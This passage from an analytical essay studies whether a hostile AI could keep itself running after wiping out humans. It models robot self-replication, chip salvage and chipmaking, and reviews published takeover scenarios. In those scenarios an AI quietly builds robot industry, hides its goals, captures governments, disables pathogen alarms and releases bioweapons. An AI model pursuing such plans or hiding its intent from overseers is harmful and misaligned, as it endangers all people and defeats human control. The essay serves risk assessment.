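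How long the supply lasted would therefore depend on how many chips the AI had to run at once, and especially on how many it took to control a robot. If one GPU could control one robot, ten million GPUs would be far more than the AI needed at first. If each robot took 10,000 GPUs, ten million could control only 1,000 robots. Each robot's chips would then need 10 megawatts, which would take a quarter of a square kilometre of solar panels to supply, and the robots might spend all their time maintaining the computers that controlled them. People who expect human-level intelligence to need little computing therefore find salvage more plausible than people who expect it to need a great deal.

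### Worn robots and poor copies

Robots would probably wear out before the chips. In the conversation, Lee describes a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repair after a few days of use. A human body, given food and rest, can work for decades and heals its own small injuries. Lee also imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out, but after a catastrophe there would be no factory to send it to.

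Critics of the salvage reply add that a clumsy robot building another from car parts would make one clumsier than itself, and each generation would be worse than the last. Each job would also wear down the robot that did it. If these losses added up, the robots would become less capable until none could build another.

People who think an AI could rebuild from salvage answer that students have built simple remotely operated robots, for about $20,000 each, that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal, and that engineers make good mechanical hands from widely available parts. But the students and engineers bought their parts from working factories. Good parts would be easy to find at first, since the world has more than a billion cars and a modern one contains dozens of small electric motors. But a motor that raises a window is not precise enough for a finger, and robots would compete for the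 few kinds that are.

Copies also need not be poor, because a workshop can make parts more precise than the tools it started with by measuring the parts and correcting errors. Human industry developed this way. An AI would have measuring instruments and good machine tools left over from human factories, but whether it could use them well enough would depend on how good its first robots were.

### A model of robots building robots

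Suppose each robot contributes enough work to build *b* new robots a month and lasts *L* months on average. It builds *b* × *L* successors in its lifetime. The robots multiply if that number is above one and die out if it is below one. The stock grows each month by *b* − 1/*L* of its size and doubles in 0.69/(*b* − 1/*L*) months.

If *b* is 0.1, ten robots working together finish one new robot a month. With an average life of 12 months, each robot builds 1.2 successors, so the stock grows by one-sixtieth a month and doubles in about 42 months. If the chips lasted five to seven years, the stock would double only one and a half to two times before they failed from age. If the robots lasted six months on average, each would build only 0.6 successors, and the stock would halve about every ten months.

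| Robots built per robot per month | Average life | Successors per robot | Time to double or halve | Stock after 5 years (start = 1) | Stock after 7 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 months | 0.6 | Halves in 10 months | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| 0.05 | 12 months | 0.6 | Halves in 21 months | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 12 months | 1.2 | Doubles in 42 months | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| 0.1 | 36 months | 3.6 | Doubles in 10 months | 76 | 430 |
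| 0.2 | 12 months | 2.4 | Doubles in 6 months | 1,100 | 18,000 |

Small changes in the assumptions greatly change the outcome. An AI that started with 1,000 robots would have about 2,700 after five years in the 12-month case. It would have more than a million if it could build them twice as fast, and about 140 if it could build them only half as fast. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, because robots that can build robots from scrap don't exist yet.

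These figures assume that robots only build other robots. They would also have to gather solar panels, look after chips and repair each other. In the 12-month case, they could spend only a sixth of their time on this other work before their numbers began to shrink. If each robot were out of action for one day a week while another robot repaired it, two of every seven robot-days would be lost. That would reduce *b* from 0.1 to about 0.07, and the robots would die out. In the 36-month case, they could spend nearly three-quarters of their time on other work and still multiply.

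Loss of precision has a similar effect. Suppose each robot builds 10 per cent fewer successors than a robot of the previous generation did. If the original robots build 1.2 successors each, the next generation builds 1.08 each and the one after that builds 0.97, so every later generation is smaller than the last. If the original robots build 3.6 each, thirteen generations pass before the robots fail to replace themselves, and by then the latest generation has about 4,600 robots for every original one. An AI that started with the better robots would therefore have much longer to fix the problem.

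The starting number also matters, because a small stock of robots can die out by bad luck even if it would grow on average. If robots break and are built at random times in the 12-month case, a stock of two has about a 69 per cent chance of eventually dying out. For ten robots the chance is 16 per cent, and for fifty it is about one in 9,000. Cotra believes manufacturers already build thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, although the robots are not yet very useful, so the two-robot example probably makes salvage look riskier than it would be.

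If the AI could make its chips last 30 years, the 12-month case would look much better, because the stock would grow about 400-fold, enough to turn 1,000 robots into 400,000. Slow growth is a problem for the AI only if something is running out or somebody might attack. If every human were dead, the AI could take as long as its hardware lasted. But if 800,000 people survived, as in RAND's example of a pathogen attack, it would also have to protect thinly guarded solar panels from people with good reason to destroy them.

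### A slower way to make chips

An AI would not have to rebuild the present chip industry. Companies have designed their supply chains to make chips cheaply in huge numbers, and nobody has tried to find the simplest supply chain that works. Leading factories print patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light, using some of the most complicated machines in the world. Electron-beam lithography instead draws the pattern with a narrow beam of electrons. Its machines are much simpler and can draw very fine details, but they are far too slow for ordinary mass production. People who think an AI could rebuild from salvage suggest that it could make up for the slowness by building enormous numbers of these machines.

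By a rough calculation, one machine could make about 13 large AI chips a year. Such a chip has an area of about 8 square centimetres. The light-sensitive coatings that chipmakers use also respond to electrons, and a typical one needs about 100 millionths of a coulomb of charge per square centimetre. A fine electron beam might carry 10 billionths of an ampere. If the pattern covers half the chip, drawing one layer takes about 11 hours, so a chip with 60 layers takes about four weeks.

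If chips last six years, an AI that runs 10,000 of them has to replace about 1,700 a year, which would take around 130 machines. An AI that runs ten million chips would need around 130,000 machines. The real numbers would be higher, because every chipmaker produces some faulty chips and a beginner would produce more.

Drawing the pattern is only one step in making a chip. The AI would still need very pure silicon, special gases and chemicals, vacuum pumps, and machines to deposit and etch each layer. It might simplify some of these too, but a crude beam machine does not make silicon easier to purify. An AI that needed only a few thousand chips could rely for years on supplies left in human warehouses while it learned by trial and error. If it needed millions, it would have to build most of a chip industry before the old chips failed, using robots that it was also still learning to build.

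## Could robots replace human industry before an attack?

An AI could wait to attack until robots ran the mines, power stations and chip factories, so that it wouldn't have to replace human industry before its own hardware failed. It would then lose very little when people died, and it could use any weapon that leaves machines intact, such as a pathogen. According to Premise 6, only nanotechnology could give an AI the capacity to replace human industry in time for such an attack. Ordinary robots are the most obvious counterexample, although nobody has yet built robots that could do all this work.

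### Three stages, with nanotechnology last

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note for the organisation Forethought, considers what would happen if AI could automate physical work as well as thinking. Robot factories would build more and better robot factories, so industry would grow faster and faster. Davidson and Hadshar describe the note as rough and are not very confident in its methods or conclusions.

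Davidson and Hadshar expect this growth to come in three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, who wear cameras and microphones so that it can watch and advise each of them in real time. They guess that better workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving to manual jobs would double it again, for a twelvefold increase that they round down to ten. This stage could begin early because it needs no new kind of machine, but the AI would still depend on millions of human workers.

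There is a limit to how efficiently people can work, so growth beyond it would require robots. People would keep the jobs where they had the greatest advantage over robots until robots did those better too. Robots could then build more robots without human help. The whole set of factories would reproduce together, rather than any single robot copying itself. For example, one factory might make the motors for a robot's hand, and another might make the machines in the first factory. Many of the early robots would probably be humanoid, because people designed most existing equipment for human bodies.

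Nanotechnology would come last, after ordinary factories reached a limit on how fast they could build large objects. Small objects are quicker to make. Bacteria, for example, reproduce faster than larger organisms, partly because they have more surface area for their weight and can take in materials faster. Designers would therefore keep making machines smaller until they reached the molecular scale.

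If this order is right, an AI would have replaced human industry before it had nanotechnology, and nanotechnology would only speed up what robots were already doing. But Davidson and Hadshar allow that AI might develop advanced nanotechnology without an industrial explosion first, as Yudkowsky imagines. They expect their order if progress is gradual, and they don't try to show that an AI could not skip a stage.

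### How quickly could robots double?

The most recent doubling in the number of robots worldwide took six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that a robot economy using today's physical technology, with unlimited AI to control it, might double in about a year.

One of their methods compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The note gives these figures in billions, evidently by mistake, but the ratio is the same.) If all this output consisted of new factories and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut that time by a factor of two to four, though complex factories often take more than a year to build.

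Davidson and Hadshar also estimate the doubling time from how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its price, though they trust this method less than their other one. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the average worker's pace would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price includes only a small share of the factory's cost, which is spread over many years of production. Robots that doubled every five months would need new factories within weeks, which would be extremely expensive. Allowing for this raises the estimate to one or two years, and free AI labour in design and management brings it back to about one year.

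The note's main text gives about a year and its appendix gives "a few years", so the estimate is loose. It may also be too short for an AI that has to manage without people. Factories depend on power stations, mines and railways, so a self-sufficient economy would have to double those too, and they tend to need more capital per dollar of output than factories do.

Growth could also speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect, based on the history of other industries, that the number of robots will double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. They suggest that the doubling time could eventually fall to as little as days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

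Growing from 10,000 capable robots to 10 million is a 1,000-fold increase, or about ten doublings. In the last column of the table, the growth rate is assumed to double after every three doublings of the robot population, the figure Davidson and Hadshar give for the whole economy.

| First doubling takes | Basis | Ten doublings at a steady rate | Ten doublings with growth speeding up |
|---|---|---|---|
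| 6 years | Latest doubling of the world's robots | 60 years | 32 years |
| 2 years | American factories' output and capital | 20 years | 11 years |
| 1 year | Davidson and Hadshar's main estimate | 10 years | 5.4 years |
| 5 months | A robot earning its own price, with no new factories | 4.2 years | 2.2 years |
| 3 months | Four doublings a year | 2.5 years | 1.3 years |

Ten million robots might not be enough. In his conversation with Cotra, Lee talks of 100 million to a billion, and thinks it would take ten to twenty years to reach that number from a working prototype. Starting from 10,000 robots, it would take 13 to 17 doublings, or 13 to 17 years at one doubling a year. That falls within Lee's estimate, so his scepticism is compatible with a growth rate close to Davidson and Hadshar's. His main doubt is whether anybody is close to a working prototype.

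### The parts that have to come from outside

In autumn 2026 the Chinese company PrimeBOT doubled its total output from 5,000 robots to 10,000 in 14 days, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. If the total kept doubling every 14 days, it would reach 10 million in 20 weeks. But PrimeBOT's robots are home companions and assistants and do not build other robots. The company could grow so fast because a much larger human economy supplied it with motors, chips, batteries and workers.

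A robot economy without people would have to supply nearly everything it needs, because even a small gap can stop growth. Suppose the robots can make 99 per cent of each new robot by value, and people supply the other 1 per cent, a set of precision bearings. If people can deliver a million sets a year, the robots can build at most a million new robots a year, whether there are two million of them or two hundred million. Growth is then steady instead of exponential. If each robot lasts five years, the total stops rising at five million, because a million wear out every year by that point.

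If people stopped delivering bearings altogether, a stockpile would not sustain rapid growth for long. If the number of robots started at one million and doubled every year, they would use up ten million sets of bearings in about three and a half years, even if no robots wore out. A stockpile ten times as large would last only about three years longer. If the AI only replaced worn-out robots, however, ten million sets would last 50 years, since a million robots with five-year lifespans would need 200,000 replacements a year.

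Closure therefore matters much more to an AI that wants to expand than to one that only wants to survive. An AI that only wants to survive could attack while it still couldn't make a few of the parts it needs, if it had a good supply of them and they kept well in storage. Bearings would probably keep well, but chips, which would be the hardest parts for robots to make, might not.

Davidson and Hadshar doubt that raw materials would hold back growth for long, because people have dealt with past shortages by finding substitutes, using less or mining more efficiently. This argument works well for copper or lithium, but less well for complicated parts, since someone has to learn to make them and build the factory. Davidson and Hadshar accept that if one type of factory or machine improved more slowly than the rest and had no substitute, it could hold up everything else.

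Governments can also cut off the supply of parts. From 29 December 2026, Chinese exporters will need licences to ship certain legged robots and some robotic joints and software abroad, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard*. A robot industry in another country that relied on Chinese joints could run short of them, however many robots it already had.

### Why Cotra and Lee disagree

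In their 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Lee gave very different estimates of when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, and says in her own essay that it might happen within five. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within twenty years, with a median estimate of fifty years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

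One reason is that they disagree about why today's humanoid robots are not very useful. Lee points to their bodies, especially their hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely in many directions. Dancing looks impressive but is fairly easy for a robot, he says, whereas picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right force. *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (People's Daily Online, 2026) gives the example of separating two pieces of fabric. A robot distorts the cloth if it grips too hard and can't pick it up if it grips too gently.

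Cotra thinks software is a bigger obstacle for robots than hardware, as she believes it was for self-driving cars. If she is right, better software could make robots useful very quickly, and companies would already have built many of the robots' bodies. If Lee is right, each advance would need new hardware, which takes longer to design and manufacture.

Recent evidence leans towards Cotra on this point. According to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, the best robot hands now match or surpass the dexterity of a human hand. OpenAI's language model Astra was not designed to control machines, yet it can teach itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robotic arm. The co-founder of one robotics laboratory expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble other robots like itself. But he has an interest in saying so, and assembling a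 robot from finished parts is much easier than making the parts.

Lee's argument about repair and cost is stronger. Six years before the debate, he visited Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunch on university campuses, and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The technology worked, but the robots still haven't spread that widely. He suspects they needed too much engineering and maintenance for a business with thin profits. Lee thinks making a robot that heals as a body does may be as hard as copying a bird. People can build airliners, but they are nowhere near building something that can land on a branch and is as energy-efficient as a bird.

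His other argument is that companies have little reason to automate the last 1 per cent of tasks. A simple machine bolted to the floor can often do 90 per cent of a job more cheaply than a humanoid robot, and a person can carry boxes to it and fix it when it jams. Companies therefore automate 95 to 99 per cent of the work, keep a few people, and expand. It is also hard to predict how long the last steps will take. Ten years ago, Waymo's self-driving cars could handle 99 per cent of cases, but nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent.

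Cotra replies that specialised machines will do the easy physical tasks and general-purpose robots will do the rest, much as language models learned to code, converse and write essays at around the same time. She also expects AI companies and chipmakers to race to automate their own operations. She thinks regulation, culture and physical obstacles would delay this by at most a couple of years once AI systems were capable of it.

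Lee's argument is about profit, but an AI that wanted to outlive people would have other reasons to automate. If it controlled enough money, it could put robots into jobs that people did more cheaply, and this might look like bad business rather than a threat. So even if the market left 1 per cent of tasks to people, a determined AI might automate those too. It would still have to solve the hardest problems, with fewer paying customers to share the cost.

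Cotra says she would expect self-sufficiency later if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years. Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots would make him expect it sooner, even if their hands were poor, because people could redesign machines to have bigger knobs that the robots could use.

### Robots in late 2026

The number of humanoids is rising rapidly, though sources disagree on the count. Fortune (2026) reports that companies shipped more than 13,000 in 2025. For the first half of 2026, TechNode (2026) gives about 19,100, while ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that a Chinese industry alliance counted more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Global Times reports that China's industry ministry says the country produced over 40,000 in that half-year and expects more than 100,000 for the full year. Some of the difference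 probably comes from counting robots built rather than shipped, or from defining humanoids differently.

Even the lowest of these counts exceeds the total for 2025, so by Lee's test he should expect self-sufficient AI somewhat sooner. The market research firm behind TechNode's figure expects 60,000 shipments in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030. At that rate, yearly output would double about every 16 months, a little slower than the one-year doubling in the table.

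Most of these robots do little for industry. Counterpoint Research (2026) found that more than 60 per cent of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research or collecting training data. Manufacturing took 13 per cent and warehouses 5 per cent. TechNode's source puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70 per cent, but that figure could include robots that companies hire out to dance.

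City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* gives the most detailed factory figures, from a Chinese maker of wheel bearings where about a dozen humanoid robots load and unload parts. At first the robots could not hold the parts steadily, and it took about 15,000 practice grasps to fix this. They now succeed more than 98 per cent of the time, but each load takes them 35 to 40 seconds, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker.

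At this speed, a robot with a 98 per cent success rate fails about every half hour. If a person has to fix each failure, the factory still depends on people. The robots have also run for only about 1,000 hours in a year. They handled 60,000 parts in that time, or one a minute, so the 1,000 hours are probably the total for all of them, which would be around 80 hours each.

These figures also lengthen the estimated payback time. Davidson and Hadshar assumed that a robot would work twice as fast as an average person, but the robots in the bearing factory work at about 40 per cent of a skilled worker's speed. If they ran day and night and the other assumptions stayed the same, they would take about two years to earn back their price instead of five months, not counting the cost of new factories.

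BMW's trial in South Carolina was longer but just as narrow. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* ("Humanoids in car factories are still losing to people") reports that a humanoid there worked for more than 1,250 hours over eleven months and loaded 90,000 sheet-metal parts, one every 50 seconds. This was its only task, and people had prepared the workplace for it and supervised it. In general, humanoids slow down or stop when a part is different or something unexpected happens. No company has yet shown publicly that using them on a production line pays for itself.

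Robots are also starting to work on AI hardware. City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* reports that the manufacturer AgiBot showed a humanoid at a Shanghai trade fair inserting optical connectors of the kind used in AI data centres, and that a factory in the city already uses robot arms to install memory cards in servers. An AI without people would need robots to do this sort of maintenance. But humanoids are probably at least eight years away from doing skilled jobs in car making, such as fitting wiring, welding and painting, according to City News Service.

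Conventional factory robots are far more common than humanoids. China made 729,000 industrial robots between January and August 2026, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot upstart sets goal of selling at least 10,000 humanoid robots*. These robots do a lot of welding, lifting and assembly, so humanoid numbers alone understate how far automation has gone. Yet Shanghai's target for 2028 is only 600 industrial robots for every 10,000 workers, or about one for every 17. Even a very automated city plans to employ many people for years to come.

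### Build first, attack afterwards

Two published scenarios describe how an AI might use robots to replace human industry before an attack. The better known is AI 2027, a forecast written as a story by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In one of its two endings, the United States and China each have a superintelligent AI by 2028. Each AI convinces its country that the other is building terrifying weapons. Both countries set up special economic zones where their AIs plan everything and the usual regulations do not apply.

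At first the AI directs human workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, as in Davidson and Hadshar's first stage. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. The two AIs then agree on a single successor that secretly serves neither country. People live well on a basic income and trust the AI more each week that nothing goes wrong. By 2030 the robots have filled the zones and much of the ocean, and the AI easily gets permission to expand into areas where people live. A few months later it releases biological weapons that kill most people within hours. Drones kill the survivors, and the robot economy keeps running.

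A million robots a month would be about 120 times the production rate China expects for 2026. If each robot weighed 60 kilograms, a year's output would weigh about 0.7 million tonnes, or around half a per cent of the weight of all the cars and trucks made in a year, so the amount of material would not be a problem. The difficulty would be making enough precise motors, gears and chips so soon. AI 2027 assumes that superintelligent planners could convert existing factories, as governments did in the Second World War, but faster.

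In AI 2027, the robot economy doubles in about a year on its own, and faster while it can trade with people. One basis for this estimate is that a car factory produces roughly its own weight in cars within a year. This is weak evidence, because a car factory mostly assembles parts made elsewhere and has very low closure, and cars are much simpler than car factories. Davidson and Hadshar also estimate about a year, but this is little extra evidence because AI 2027 refers readers to their work.

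In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doubts that the final attack would work. He argues that cleaner indoor air, rapid testing and stronger immune defences could reduce the spread of airborne diseases ten- to twentyfold, and that if enough places also sequenced viruses in real time, a disease could hardly reach the whole world without setting off alarms. This is a good argument against an attack by an AI that controls little else. It is weaker against the AI in the story, which by 2030 has captured governments and the media and could neglect the alarms or switch them off. That AI would also have an army of drones, so the disease would not have to kill everyone or stay secret for long.

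In the other scenario, from the LessWrong post that lists five criteria for an AI's infrastructure, an AI takes over a country, builds robots there and then attacks. It might gain power through a coup or by secretly advising an elected leader, and it would rule through people so that nobody noticed. Building the robots would take around a year, and the attack would use several weapons together.

This route needs a less capable AI, but the timetable looks too short. According to the post, the robot industry would have to grow to about the size of the world economy. A country with a tenth of the world's output would need more than three doublings to get there, and one with a hundredth would need nearly seven. To finish in a year, either country's industry would have to double every two to four months from the start. At Davidson and Hadshar's rate, it would take three to seven years. An AI might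 need much less, though, since its industry would have to match the world economy only if it had to win a long war or expand quickly afterwards.

Taking over one country at a time also gives other AIs the chance to take over other countries, as the post points out. The attacker might then face rival AIs that have their own robot industries and don't depend on people either.

### Would people notice and stop it?

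People would certainly see a robot build-up on this scale, which is a serious problem for the LessWrong route. The AI has to keep its control of the country secret for years while industry there grows at an unheard-of rate. The post suggests building underground, but the robots could not use sunlight there, and a large economy gives off heat and needs mines and transport. If a nuclear-armed neighbour realised that an AI had seized power, it might well attack before the robots were ready.

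Critics of this objection reply that an AI would not need to hide its robots, because people would pay for them. Companies would buy robots that cut their costs, and customers would choose the cheaper goods. As the robot economy grew, its owners could outbid everyone else for land, security services and political influence. People might eventually lose their farms and cities to what seemed more like a powerful landlord than an invading army, and would find it hard to organise against it.

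Events so far support this reply. Fortune reports that Chinese robot companies have massive state support under the national plan for 2026 to 2030. Shanghai wants 8,000 humanoid robots on its production lines by 2028. Nobody had to deceive these governments into wanting robots, because they expect robots to bring growth and solve labour shortages. A country that refused to use them would also worry about falling behind its rivals.

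Governments see some of the danger. China says its new export controls cover robots that could have military uses, and its industry ministry has proposed that every humanoid carry a unique, tamper-proof identifier, according to Global Times. Identifiers would make the robots easier to count and trace. But the export controls don't limit how many robots China builds for itself, and neither measure would reveal whether an AI controlling the robots had its own goals.

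The objection is therefore strong against a secret build-up but weak against one that people want. To stop a build-up they wanted, people would have to recognise what the AI intended, and they would have more time to do so if the build-up were slow. Suppose the AI had a 5 per cent chance each year of making a mistake serious enough for people to shut the project down. The chance of at least one such mistake would be about 12 per cent over two and a half years and about 40 per cent over ten. A patient AI might still wait if it thought it could keep its mistakes rare.

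People would also have to act while the robots still needed human-made parts, which people could stop supplying. Later, if robots grew the food and ran the hospitals, switching them off might hurt people almost as much as it hurt the AI. The change might not be obvious at the time. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people still do a few tasks, and nobody is sure whether the AI systems could manage without people.

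## Could engineered biology both kill and manufacture?

Engineered biology is the closest rival to molecular nanotechnology, since some living things cause disease and others make fuel, medicines and timber. It would design organisms or cell-like systems that use the proteins and nucleic acids of ordinary life to make chosen products. These systems would copy themselves without a factory, as a bacterium can from sugar, water and a few salts. Robots, by contrast, could replace human industry only if thousands of different factories expanded together.

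The organism that killed people would be different from the ones that worked for the AI afterwards, but both would be made by the same method, redesigning living things. Nanotechnology could also be one technology in this sense, with different devices built by a shared method. Since a pathogen might do most of the killing, the harder question is whether organisms could make what an AI needs.

Some people who argue that an AI must have its own industry before it attacks consider living cells as well as diamond machines. They imagine an AI making algae build enough computing hardware to keep it running after everyone has died.

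### What organisms make for industry today

People already use microbes to manufacture on a very large scale. Yeast turns sugar into more than 110 billion litres (about 90 million tonnes) of fuel ethanol a year. Bacteria make millions of tonnes of amino acids for food and animal feed, and engineered strains make insulin. A factory that opened in Iowa in 2025 uses engineered bacteria to make about 65,000 tonnes of butanediol, an ingredient of spandex and some plastics, a year from maize sugar.

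Bacteria also multiply much faster than any robot factory could. *E. coli* can divide every 30 minutes. At that rate, the descendants of one cell weighing 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms would weigh a tonne after 60 doublings, or 30 hours. In practice, they would stop growing long before that unless somebody supplied more than half a tonne of sugar, a great deal of oxygen and constant cooling. Industrial fermentation plants do this with sterile steel tanks, pumps and sensors. The bacteria can copy themselves, but they can't copy the tanks or grow the maize that provides the sugar, so the fermentation plant as a whole has low closure.

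Some bacteria don't need food from farms. In 2024 the Finnish company Solar Foods opened a factory that can make about 160 tonnes of protein a year from bacteria that live on hydrogen and carbon dioxide. The hydrogen comes from splitting water with electricity, so an AI could use solar power to feed such bacteria, though it would still need the panels and the tanks.

Trees and algae can grow outdoors without either. If plants covered 1,000 square kilometres and stored 1 per cent of the sunlight falling on them, a high rate for plants, they would produce a million tonnes of dry matter in about 100 days. The air-fed nanomachines in the earlier calculation would take 19 days on the same land. Biology is slower, but not by enough to rule it out, and an AI could start with existing forests.

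Evolution causes a different problem. Suppose engineered bacteria spend some of their energy making a product the AI wants, and mutants that don't make it divide 11 times in the time the others take to divide 10 times. If one cell in a million starts as a mutant, mutants will make up half the population after about 200 generations, or about four days at 30 minutes a generation. Manufacturers deal with this by regularly starting again from frozen stock. An AI could do the same in a tank, but it would be much harder in a lake or a forest.

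### Metals, motors and electric power

An industry that could run an AI needs much more than chemicals and timber. The table compares those needs with what living things can supply.

| Need | What living things supply | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals and fuels | Alcohols, oils, medicines, ingredients of plastics | Tanks and a supply of food |
| Structural materials | Wood, bone, silk, shell | Materials that withstand great heat |
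| Metals | Bacteria that dissolve copper out of ore | Solid metal in bulk |
| Motors | Muscle, and tiny rotating motors inside cells | Large motors that run without rest |
| Electric power | Fuel to burn, brief shocks from electric eels | A large, steady current |
| Computing | Brains, slow circuits made of DNA | A way to run an existing AI |

Biology does best on structural materials. In *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, the chemist-blogger bhauth replies to Yudkowsky's argument that flesh is weak because weak forces hold proteins together. According to bhauth, spider silk can have a higher tensile strength than steel, and the structural parts of wood can be stronger than steel of the same weight. Diamond is weaker in practice than in theory. Thin diamond films broke at 230 to 410 megapascals, and bhauth says carbon fibre is stronger, cheaper and more reliable.

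In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare diamond's strength in gigapascals with wood's in megapascals. Their figure is for flawless diamond, whereas bhauth's figures are for manufactured diamond, which contains cracks and other faults. A commenter on bhauth's post replies that nanotechnology could bring a material much closer to its theoretical strength by controlling its fine structure. That may be true, but an AI could build most of what it needs without such materials, as people do.

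Metals are harder for engineered biology to produce. Mining companies use bacteria to get copper out of low-grade ore, but the copper ends up dissolved in acid, and the companies need electricity to turn it into metal. bhauth (2023) explains in *grey goo is unlikely* why a microscopic machine could not easily grow a metal part. It would have to add atoms to the surface, and in air or water each new layer of a metal such as aluminium would turn into oxide. Some bacteria do deposit specks of gold, which hardly corrodes, but no known organism grows anything like a copper wire.

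The electric motors that drive pumps and robots use magnetic fields from coils of wire, so they are difficult to make without metal. They also work better when they are large. Cells have rotating motors driven by a flow of ions, but these are far too small to turn a pump. On a larger scale, living things use muscle. In 2025 researchers in Japan demonstrated an 18-centimetre artificial hand moved by human muscle grown in a laboratory. Its muscles tired after about ten minutes and recovered within an hour. Lee thinks robots made of steel and plastic may never match that ability to recover, but the hand is far from able to do factory work.

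Living things are also a poor source of electricity. An electric eel can produce up to 860 volts, but only in pulses lasting a few thousandths of a second. An AI would do better to burn wood in a power station. If plants store 1 per cent of sunlight averaging 200 watts per square metre, and the power station turns 35 per cent of their energy into electricity, each square metre of plants supplies 0.7 watts. A square metre of solar panel in the same place supplies about 40 watts. A one-kilowatt GPU would need around 1,400 square metres of fast-growing plants or 25 square metres of panels. Robots would also have to cut and carry the plants.

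### Cells built from scratch

All the industrial organisms above are modified versions of ones that evolved. Biologists are also trying to make simpler cells that they understand completely, which might be easier to turn into factories. In 2016 the J. Craig Venter Institute reported a bacterium stripped of nearly every gene it could live without, leaving 473. It still divided about every three hours, but its makers did not know what 149 of those genes did.

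A team led by Katarzyna Adamala, who also helped warn about mirror bacteria, has since taken the opposite approach and assembled a cell from non-living chemicals. Hunt (2026), in *Scientists say they have built a cell from scratch*, reports that the cell, called SpudCell, feeds, grows and divides for about five generations. Its genome has 90,000 base pairs, or letters of DNA, compared with 4.6 million in *E. coli*. Each generation takes about 12 hours, so a single SpudCell could have at most 32 descendants after two and a half days. *E. coli* could go through 120 generations in that time.

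SpudCell also can't make its own ribosomes, so the team supplies ribosomes from *E. coli*. According to Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* (2026), SpudCell has no defences and no good way to remove waste, and it is not alive by any definition. Adamala told Hunt that it "cannot make anything useful" because it is not efficient enough.

The team released its paper in July 2026, before any journal had reviewed it, and one prominent synthetic biologist declined to assess it for that reason. Others were enthusiastic. Jack Szostak, who studies the origins of life, told Quanta Magazine that he knew of no other attempt to build a cell from biological components that had got so far.

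An AI could model SpudCell much more easily than a natural cell, because Adamala knows every ingredient in SpudCell and its concentration. SpudCell also shows that designers can find workable alternatives to what evolution has produced. Natural cells use an internal framework to split, while SpudCell makes proteins that crowd against its membrane until it divides. This method works much less well than the natural one, and none of this brings anyone closer to growing a motor or a chip.

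### Running an AI on DNA or neurons

Computing is the biggest gap in the case for engineered biology. One commenter on *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* says sceptics want evidence for the assumption that an AI could use nanotechnology or biotechnology to make something as good as today's chips without giant supply chains or long series of slow experiments. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* asserts, without giving a reason, that an AI's computations cannot move into living material at all.

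Storing an AI in DNA would take little space. Each base pair can hold two bits, so a model with a trillion two-byte parameters would need 8 trillion base pairs, which weigh about nine billionths of a gram. That is as much DNA as in the genomes of 1.7 million *E. coli* cells, so it would not fit in one bacterium, but a small drop of liquid could hold it.

Using the stored model would be much harder. Many of today's largest AI models use only a few per cent of their parameters to produce each word, but in a model with a trillion parameters that is still tens of billions, and the selection changes from word to word. The enzymes that copy DNA in bacteria read about 1,000 letters a second, so one of them would take nearly eight years to read 3 per cent of the model. A billion enzymes working in parallel would take about a quarter of a second, but they would also have to find the right stretches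 of DNA and combine their results, and nobody has a design for that.

Researchers have built small computers out of DNA. In 2011 a team at the California Institute of Technology made a circuit of 130 DNA strands that calculated the square roots of four-bit numbers, rounded down. Each calculation took up to ten hours, whereas a silicon circuit would take around a billionth of a second. In 2025 researchers at the same institute reported DNA networks that could learn from examples to sort simple patterns of 100 bits. A much older comment in the online discussion *For FAI* points out that molecular computers can in principle carry out any computation but are too slow and expensive for practical use, which is still true.

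Living tissue can support intelligence, even though neurons are much slower than silicon. Neurons are faster than DNA circuits, but Yudkowsky and Soares write that transistors switch tens of millions of times faster than the fastest neurons. Brains make up for this by having billions of neurons that work at the same time. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, a fiftieth of what a single GPU and its electronics might use, and bhauth argues that brains are more energy-efficient than silicon for many tasks.

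People have done much less with neurons outside a brain. In 2022 the Australian company Cortical Labs reported that about 800,000 human and mouse neurons on a chip had learned to play the video game Pong, though not well. A human brain has about 100,000 times as many neurons. In 2025 the company began selling a machine that keeps neurons alive for up to six months. Even the most pessimistic estimate of a GPU's lifespan is much longer.

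To move into a brain, an AI would also have to copy itself there. A human brain has around 100 trillion connections, enough room for a trillion parameters, but nobody can set the strength of each connection to a chosen value, and neurons work differently from the simple units in an artificial network. The AI might instead grow a new brain and teach it, but that could take years and would produce a different mind, which might not share the AI's goals.

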